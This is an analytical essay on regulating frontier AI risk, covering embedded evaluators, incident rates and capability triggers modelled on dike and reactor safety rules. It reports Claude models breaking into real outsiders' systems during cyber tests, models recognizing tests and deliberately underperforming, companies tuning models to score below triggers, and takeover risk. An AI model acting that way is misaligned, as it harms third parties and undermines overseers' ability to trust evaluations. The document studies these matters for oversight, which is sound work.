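Six METR employees started at Anthropic in October. They have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce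 and Goodfire. They also publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first large assessment at the company, states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern. But a company that challenged a limit in court would be entitled to see the basis for it, and so would the judge. A regulator would therefore need its own legal right to the unredacted evidence and a way to use it confidentially.

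In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR lacks the independence and staff for the task, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists independence as a requirement, and says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

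METR's record is somewhat reassuring, since it has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and questioned the company's judgment on a threshold. But it has also agreed each time that the risk was low. Both an honest assessor of low-risk models and an assessor under pressure would agree, so these verdicts cannot show which METR is. A better sign would be a case in which an assessor's objection delayed a release.

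Unlike a bank supervisor, an outside assessor of an AI company works by invitation, which the company can withdraw. If an assessor's risk estimate can stop a company from training a model, the law would have to guarantee the assessor's access, as well as independent appointment and pay. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a flaw in its methods would affect both assessments.

### Counting incidents

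AI agents have begun to produce incident data. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 was given internet access and told to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, with its cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations.

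Anthropic also searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cyber evaluations and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to outsiders' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that staff then found a fourth case, which the search had missed, after they came across more transcripts while preparing material for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

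| Records | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute's test runs | 9 in 43 | 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's first search | 3 in 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's wider search | 4 in 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

The rates differ by a factor of 25 million, mainly because their denominators measure different things. Most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model no chance to break into anything. The right denominator for a risk estimate is the number of times a model had a hard task, a way onto the internet and no safeguards, but nobody has published that number. The numerators are not fully comparable either, because the searches and the tests involved different models and may have used different criteria to separate minor cases from serious ones.

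Anthropic's four cases also had a common cause. All happened in evaluations by the same outside partner, whose misconfigured system connected the models to the internet. Like the three meltdowns at Fukushima, they are weaker evidence of how often independent failures occur than four separate cases would be. By contrast, if the 43 test runs were independent, they are enough to estimate that the true rate under the test conditions is between about 11 and 35 percent. A regulator could enforce a limit on a rate measured this way, as long as the test conditions stayed the same.

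### Models that recognize tests

Test results are a poor guide to real use if the model behaves differently in tests. Suppose evaluators give a model 1,000 opportunities to misbehave and it takes none of them. If the tests resemble real use, the evaluators can be 95 percent confident that the model misbehaves in fewer than 3 of 1,000 real cases. But if the model recognized 900 of the tests and was careful in those, only the other 100 count, and the upper bound rises to 3 in 100. If it recognized all of them, the tests provide no upper bound on the real rate.

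Evaluators cannot reliably tell whether a model has recognized that it is being tested. A model may write in its reasoning that it seems to be in a test, but it can also notice without writing so. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its August assessment that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

This weakens capability thresholds as well as risk estimates. A model that notices it is being tested on its ability to design a weapon could deliberately do badly. A low score therefore no longer proves that a model lacks the ability, although a high score still proves that it has it. A rule that imposes duties after a high score may miss the dangerous models it is meant to catch.

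A model can also mistake a real system for part of a test. In Anthropic's four incidents, evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the systems it broke into were real. Such cases do not show how often a model would attack a system it had correctly identified as real.

Records of ordinary use avoid part of the problem, because the model is not being tested. But Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts only by computer. A simpler filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. Ordinary use also rarely gives a model the chance to do something catastrophic, so a clean record is weak evidence of what it would do if it had one.

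### Frequent harms and final ones

For phishing, fraud and ransomware, analysts can soon see when an estimate is wrong. If they predict 100 successful attacks of one kind in a year and 150 occur, chance is unlikely to explain the difference, at least if the attacks are independent. They can then correct the model and make a new prediction. The data are poor because victims hide attacks and criminals disclose little about failed ones. Methods also change quickly. Murray and colleagues mention a ransomware gang that used to lock files as well as steal them but now mostly just steals them. Reporting requirements could improve the data within a few years. Before holding one company to a limit, a regulator would still have to find out which attackers used AI and which company's AI they used.

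The risk of biological attacks is harder to estimate. Evaluators can measure how much a model helps novices with individual steps of an attack, but so few people have attempted one that nobody knows how many would try if it became easier. Evaluators can still estimate which safeguard reduces the risk most, because the unknown number of attackers is the same for each, but they cannot yet tell whether the expected deaths are below a limit.

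The track record will never be long enough to show that the risk of an irreversible AI takeover is low. To be 95 percent confident that the risk is below 1 percent per company-month, a regulator would need about 300 company-months without a takeover. Three companies would take more than eight years to accumulate them, and their models would keep changing during that time. The AI Futures Project expects the dangerous period to last only 18 months if AI development continues at full speed. Even if the true risk were 5 percent per company-month, all three companies would have a 6 percent chance of getting through those 18 months without a takeover.

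## Deriving a checkable trigger from a risk target

AI risk estimates are too uncertain for an inspector to recalculate at every release. But a regulator may need to calculate the risk only once, to set a trigger for inspectors to check. The regulator decides how much risk is tolerable and works out what properties a dike, a reactor or an AI model must have to keep the risk below that level. Inspectors then check only for those properties. Dutch dike engineers have developed this method in great detail.

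### From a flood probability to a safety factor

The legal limit for a dike segment covers its whole length and every way it can fail, but an engineer tests one cross-section for one way of failing at a time. *Risk-based safety standards and safety assessment tools in the Netherlands* (Schweckendiek and Slomp, 2018) explains that each way of failing needs a stricter limit than the segment as a whole, because the probabilities add up. The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Milieu's 2017 assessment rules, *Regeling veiligheid primaire waterkeringen 2017 Bijlage III Sterkte en veiligheid*, therefore divided the segment's limit into fixed shares, known as a failure budget. The last column applies these shares to a segment with a limit of 1 in 3,000 a year.

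| Way of failing | Share | Limit for the segment |
|---|---|---|
| Water comes over the crest | 24% | 1 in 12,500 |
| Piping under the dike | 24% | 1 in 12,500 |
| Waves damage the outer slope | 10% | 1 in 30,000 |
| A lock or similar structure fails to close, is undermined or breaks | 8% | 1 in 37,500 |
| The inner slope slides | 4% | 1 in 75,000 |
| Other | 30% | 1 in 10,000 |

A dike that stays within every share meets the overall limit. Knoeff (2016), in *Faalkansbegroting*, a factsheet for dike managers, points out that a badly chosen budget can therefore make a design wasteful but not unsafe. A large share for water coming over the crest leads to a low, wide dike, and a large share for sliding leads to a high, narrow one with the same flood probability. If a designer rules out piping, for example with a filter, its 24 percent can be reassigned to the other ways of failing. The 30 percent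 for "other" covers loads and ways of failing for which engineers did not yet have suitable rules. Knoeff warns that it is not a reserve for poor maintenance or new discoveries.

The next step corrects for length, because a long dike has more places where the soil may be weak. Dutch engineers calculate a length factor:

N = 1 + a × L / b

L is the length of the segment, a is the share of it that is sensitive to piping, and b is the distance over which the soil is similar enough to count as one spot. With a at 0.4 and b at 300 metres, a segment of about 10 kilometres has a length factor of 14. The yearly limit for piping at a single cross-section is then:

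**1/3,000 × 0.24 / 14 = 1/175,000**

This is 58 times as strict as the legal limit for the segment. Criteria of this kind misled dike managers when they used them as the pass mark in the first assessment round. A segment can meet its limit of 1 in 3,000 even if one cross-section fails to meet 1 in 175,000, because other cross-sections and other ways of failing may contribute less than their share of the allowed failure probability.

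An inspector cannot measure a probability of 1 in 175,000, so specialists worked out in advance what safety margin corresponds to it. The engineer calculates what difference in water level across the dike would let piping undermine it, then divides this by the difference expected in a flood whose probability equals the legal limit. The result must be at least a prescribed safety factor. Knoeff gives the factors for a 25-kilometre segment with a legal limit of 1 in 3,000 and a length factor of 34.

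| Share for piping | Limit per cross-section | Safety factor |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1 in 2.6 million | 1.50 |
| 24% | 1 in 430,000 | 1.31 |
| 48% | 1 in 210,000 | 1.24 |

On the same scale, the 10-kilometre segment needs a factor of about 1.22. Suppose piping would undermine its dike at a water-level difference of 5 metres, and the flood produces a difference of 4. The ratio is 1.25, so the dike passes, but the same cross-section would fail in the 25-kilometre segment.

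The safety factor depends only weakly on the budget. A share twelve times as large lowers the factor by just 17 percent, because a slightly stronger dike is much less likely to fail. If the specialists divide the budget badly, the dike ends up somewhat too wide or too narrow, but the error does not grow when the budget is converted into the requirement that the inspector checks.

Some checks need no calculation. The 2017 rules classed piping as negligible for a sand dike on sandy ground, because the channel that piping forms under a dike needs a firm layer above it to stay open. They did the same for erosion of the outer slope where waves stay below 25 centimetres.

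Under the 2023 rules, managers determine the flood probability of the whole segment, so whether a dike passes no longer depends on the fixed budget.

### From deaths to core damage

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applied the same idea to deaths when it adopted safety goals for people living near reactors. For an average person within a mile, the risk of dying soon after a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of a fatal cancer from the reactor should be at most 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes. At the death rates of the time, these limits were about 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million per year, respectively.

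To test a reactor directly against these goals, analysts would have to model the accident, the escape of radioactive material, the weather and the evacuation. The NRC therefore also uses two surrogate criteria for earlier steps in this sequence. Damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 years (10^-4 a year). A large early release, which reaches people before they can leave, should happen less than once in 100,000 years (10^-5 a year). The stricter limit of 10^-6 a year that Behrens and Özcan cite applies to large releases of any kind.

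Simple division shows what these surrogates assume:

1. A large early release may happen with a probability of 10^-5 a year, and the goal for early deaths is 5 × 10^-7. The surrogate is strict enough if such a release would kill an average person within a mile with a probability of at most 5 percent.
2. Core damage may happen with a probability of 10^-4 a year, and the goal for cancer is 2 × 10^-6. The surrogate is strict enough if core damage would give an average person within ten miles a fatal cancer with a probability of at most 2 percent.

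A surrogate stops matching its goal when such an assumption stops being true. If the roads out of a town become so crowded that people leave too late, the 5 percent can become 10 percent even though the reactor hasn't changed. Four reactors on one site can each meet the limit for releases but together expose people nearby to four times the risk. The surrogate can also be too strict for a small reactor, because damage to its core releases less material. In a reactor with liquid fuel, "core damage" has no clear meaning.

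The goal can also leave out harm that people care about. Radiation from Fukushima caused no early deaths, but more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. A reactor could meet both the goal for early deaths and its surrogate and still pose a high risk of such an evacuation. Deriving the surrogate correctly does not fix this omission, so a regulator has to review the goal as well as the surrogate.

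### The same method for AI

Koessler and colleagues proposed a similar method for frontier AI in 2024. A company or regulator first states a risk threshold, such as how much a model may raise the likelihood that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. A risk model then shows the capability level at which the risk would reach that threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company relies mainly on it when deciding what to develop or release. Risk estimates may inform these decisions but should not determine them until they become more reliable. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to set the risk threshold.

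Deriving a threshold from a risk estimate does not remove the estimate's error, so critics can object that an estimate too unreliable to decide a release is also too unreliable to set the threshold that decides it. But the regulator makes the estimate in public, before any company has a finished model to sell, and the same error applies to every company. Touzet and colleagues describe an alternative without a derived trigger, in which independent experts audit the developer's risk model and the regulator compares the result directly with a set tolerance. This keeps the decision closer to the actual risk, but the regulator would have to settle the arguments about the risk model again for each product.

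The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls capability thresholds an effective compromise between compute and risk thresholds. It also describes thresholds based on outcomes. A company names unacceptable outcomes and the scenarios that could lead to them, then tests whether its model could uniquely enable one of those scenarios. The word "uniquely" makes this a weak trigger, because two rival models that would both enable an attack might both fall below the threshold.

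*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), written after a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society, develops the idea further. It proposes replacing the single threshold with several tiers of expected harm, each with safeguards fixed in advance. A company would get a risk budget and could choose the cheapest combination of safeguards that brings its model into an acceptable tier. Each boundary would have a safety buffer, so a model just below it would go into the stricter tier. The buffer would be larger where measurement is less precise and where the possible harm is greater.

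Caputo and colleagues would define tiers with numbers where they can. They consider cyberattacks suitable for this because minor incidents will probably come before major ones, and organisations already report many attacks. If the numbers are too uncertain, they would define tiers by representative scenarios, with the full scenario as the top tier and partial versions below it. They would use capability alone only if scenarios do not work either.

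### An invented cyber trigger

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a regulator tolerates 0.01 extra billion-dollar cyber incidents per model per year, or one per century. It expects criminals to try to use the model in 50 serious attempted attacks a year, and the company's safeguards prevent them from getting useful help in 90 percent of those attempts.

**extra incidents = attempts × share that get past the safeguards × rise in the chance of success**

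1. In 50 × 0.1 = 5 attempts a year, the criminals get the model's help.
2. The model may therefore raise the chance of success by 0.01 / 5 = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points, for example from 1 to 1.2 percent.
3. Without safeguards, the criminals would get help in all 50 attempts. The permitted rise would then be 0.01 / 50 = 0.0002, or 0.02 percentage points.

Nobody could detect a rise of 0.2 percentage points in the success rate of five real attacks a year, so the regulator needs a test. Suppose the test is a simulated attack on a company's network, and experts judge that a model that completed it in every run would raise the chance of success in a real attack by 2 points. The increase is so much smaller than the completion rate because real networks have people defending them, and few break-ins do a billion dollars of damage. If the increase is proportional to the share of runs completed,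 a rise of 0.2 points corresponds to completing 10 percent of the runs, and 0.02 points to 1 percent.

The regulator must also decide how many runs to require. A model that completes 10 percent of its runs on average has only a 5 percent chance of completing none of 29 runs. The rule could therefore require 29 runs and treat a single completion as crossing the trigger. A 1 percent trigger would require 299 runs for the same confidence.

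The short test would also fail many models that are well below the limit. A model with a true rate of 2 percent would complete at least one of the 29 runs 44 percent of the time. With 100 runs, the regulator could allow up to four completions, and the same model would pass 95 percent of the time. A company that thinks the short test is unfair to its model could pay for the longer one, as long as it is required to announce that choice before the first run.

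The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Permitted rise in success | Trigger on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 points | 10% |
| 500 attempts a year | 0.02 points | 1% |
| 5 attempts a year | 2 points | 100% |
| Safeguards stop nothing | 0.02 points | 1% |
| Safeguards stop 99% | 2 points | 100% |
| The same test score means ten times as much real success | 0.2 points | 1% |

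A tenfold error in one input moves the trigger tenfold, and no model could exceed a trigger of 100 percent. The number of attempts works like the length factor of a dike, since more chances to fail mean a stricter limit for each. But in the Dutch calculation, a twelvefold change in the budget changed the safety factor by only a sixth, while the AI calculation has nothing similar to reduce the effect of an error.

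The 90 percent figure for the safeguards is also an average over the year. If someone publishes a way around them, every attempt gets through until the company fixes the flaw. During that time, a model at the limit would cause extra incidents at ten times the tolerated rate, even though its test score was correct.

### A calculation with real tests

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to derive common triggers for all frontier companies. For cyberattacks, they applied the method of Murray and colleagues to ten types of attack. They started from worldwide cybercrime damage of about $500 billion a year. They estimated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's model from April 2026, would add $67.9 billion.

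They used $1 billion a year as the reference for tolerable harm. The figure comes from SB 53, although that law refers to a single incident and most of their total consists of small crimes. To stay below it, a company would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what public access gives them. The starting figure of $500 billion has a 90 percent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so the required access ranges from 7.4 percent at the low end to 0.74 percent at the high end. Public access fails throughout this range. Whether access for vetted customers passes depends on the inputs.

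Their trigger uses a test that the UK's AI Security Institute already runs, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A model crosses the trigger if it completes the whole attack even once, with a budget of 100 million tokens per run.

| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
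| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

Anterola and colleagues state that the trigger does not depend on the dollar calculation. They chose it because no earlier model had completed the attack, and because a line between "never" and "sometimes" is harder to dispute than a line at 5 percent. That is a reasonable way to choose a fixed trigger, but it omits the step that Koessler and colleagues consider essential, using the tolerable risk to help set the level. The trigger would therefore stay the same even if the regulator tolerated only a tenth as much harm.

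The line between "never" and "sometimes" also depends on the number of runs. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero, but with the type of interval they use, a single completion always meets this requirement. A model that completes the attack 10 percent of the time has a 35 percent chance of never completing it in ten runs. They want evaluators to fix the number of runs in advance, and that number will in effect determine how capable a model can be before it sets off the trigger.

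The results are also the best argument for triggers that are only roughly right. Anthropic's models went from no completions to six in ten within about two months. Triggers at 1 percent and at 10 percent might both have caught the same model, so a tenfold error in the calculation might not have changed when the company had to act. But when capabilities rise this fast, neither trigger gives much warning, so the company needs to have its safeguards ready before the test.

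A common trigger would have treated OpenAI and Anthropic alike. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" in cyber capability under its own framework and added safeguards, whereas Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold that Mythos Preview could cross. But no regulator can yet enforce a common trigger. SB 53, for example, penalises a company for breaking its own framework rather than for missing a shared standard.

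### No agreed risk model

The derivation fails if experts cannot agree on the model that connects capability with harm. Such disagreement shows when two competent teams, given the same evidence, set triggers that differ by more than the safety buffer. For ransomware, the estimates of human experts and of Claude differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases. In the invented example, a tenfold difference is the gap between a trigger at 10 percent and one at 1 percent.

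Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that much of their model rests on judgment. They adjusted the figures for the ten types of attack until the total was $500 billion, and they had no published source for how much each form of restricted access reduces the danger. They derived no trigger for biological weapons. Existing tests mostly measure whether a model helps with informational tasks such as planning, but the later stages require practical skill and overcoming physical obstacles, and there is no agreed way to test how much AI helps with those.

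A mistake in the structure of the model can matter as much as a missing number. If an attacker can obtain a pathogen in three independent ways, each with a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 27 percent (1 − 0.9³). An analyst who models only one of the ways underestimates the risk by almost a factor of three.

A regulator can respond by prescribing one risk model, as the Dutch did for chemical plants, and publishing every input so that measurements can gradually replace guesses. It can also enlarge the buffer, but only while the trigger remains practical to check. In the invented example, a hundredfold buffer would put the trigger at 0.1 percent, and an evaluator would need about 3,000 runs without a completed attack to show that the tested model is below it. If the disagreement is large enough to require a buffer of that size, the regulator should choose the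 trigger on other grounds, such as the first completed attack, and say openly that no risk target supports it.

### Triggers that go out of date

A trigger that is correct when the regulator sets it can be wrong a year later. One sign is that nearly every new model scores near the maximum on the test it uses. Cybench, one of the two tests that Murray and colleagues chose in 2025, had reached this point when Anterola and colleagues were looking for a test. They rejected it because the best models solved about 93 percent of its puzzles.

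Another sign is that the inputs no longer match observed events. Billion-dollar incidents are too rare for the regulator in the example to check directly whether the limit of 0.01 a year holds, but it can count serious attempts. If it expected 50 and counts 80, the permitted rise in the success rate falls from 0.2 to 0.125 percentage points.

In the tests of simulated network attacks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. A fixed budget makes results comparable, but criminals can buy more tokens as prices fall. The regulator could keep one budget for comparison and base the trigger on results at a second, larger budget, set at what a well-funded gang can afford.

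Changes can also make a trigger too strict. If companies repair their software faster, for example, the same model does less harm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines capability thresholds by how much a model adds to existing tools, with regular reassessment expected to change them as society adapts.

The simplest remedy is an expiry date, after which a stricter default replaces the trigger unless the regulator has redone the calculation. Some events should force an earlier review. Caputo and colleagues mention a skilled new group of attackers and a newly discovered way around safeguards. They would also reassess models already in use, and suggest saving effort by testing one model from a group of similar older ones. For models whose weights anyone can download, a review comes too late to restrict access, so the trigger for those models needs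 a larger buffer from the start.

### Passing the test without reducing the risk

Once a test has legal consequences, companies have a reason to try to influence the score itself, much as Dutch dike managers concentrated on getting their declarations of conformity. An AI company could train its model to do badly on one simulated network while staying just as capable on others. The signs would be scores that cluster just below the trigger, or models that do much better on unfamiliar tests of the same ability. Evaluators can look for this by keeping some versions of the test secret and changing them often.

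Safeguards give a company an even easier way to loosen a derived trigger. In the invented example, a company that persuades the regulator that its safeguards stop 95 percent of attempts instead of 90 percent doubles its permitted test score, from 10 to 20 percent, without changing the model. The regulator should therefore give credit only for safeguards that outsiders have tried to break. Anterola and colleagues list what auditors would need to measure, including how often identity checks admit the wrong people, how often users get around monitoring or the model's refusals, and how well the company protects accounts and model weights. Much of this evidence is scattered or may not be public.

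Caputo and colleagues also consider requiring certain safeguards regardless of cost, such as protection against theft of the weights. They think this might be better than a flexible risk budget while safeguards are poorly understood, or if regulators do not trust companies to weigh cost against risk. Companies would also have less reason to make optimistic claims. The law could keep the risk target in force alongside the trigger, so that a company with evidence of a higher risk could not defend itself with a passing score.

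*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes replacing the capability test with a forecast, which would trigger regulation if it were high. An outside body or government agency would build AI evaluators with read-only access to each company's code, training runs and research notes. Each evaluator would independently forecast the probability of specific dangerous events, such as a biological disaster, over the next one to twelve months.

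A company would find it harder to prepare for such evaluators than for a single test, because the evaluators could see the whole project. But an inspector could confirm only that the evaluators ran properly, not that a forecast of 1 in 10,000 was right, and evaluators built on similar models could make the same mistakes. The agency could at least score their forecasts of frequent events, such as whether a model in training will complete a simulated attack by a given date, before it lets their forecasts of disasters stop a company.
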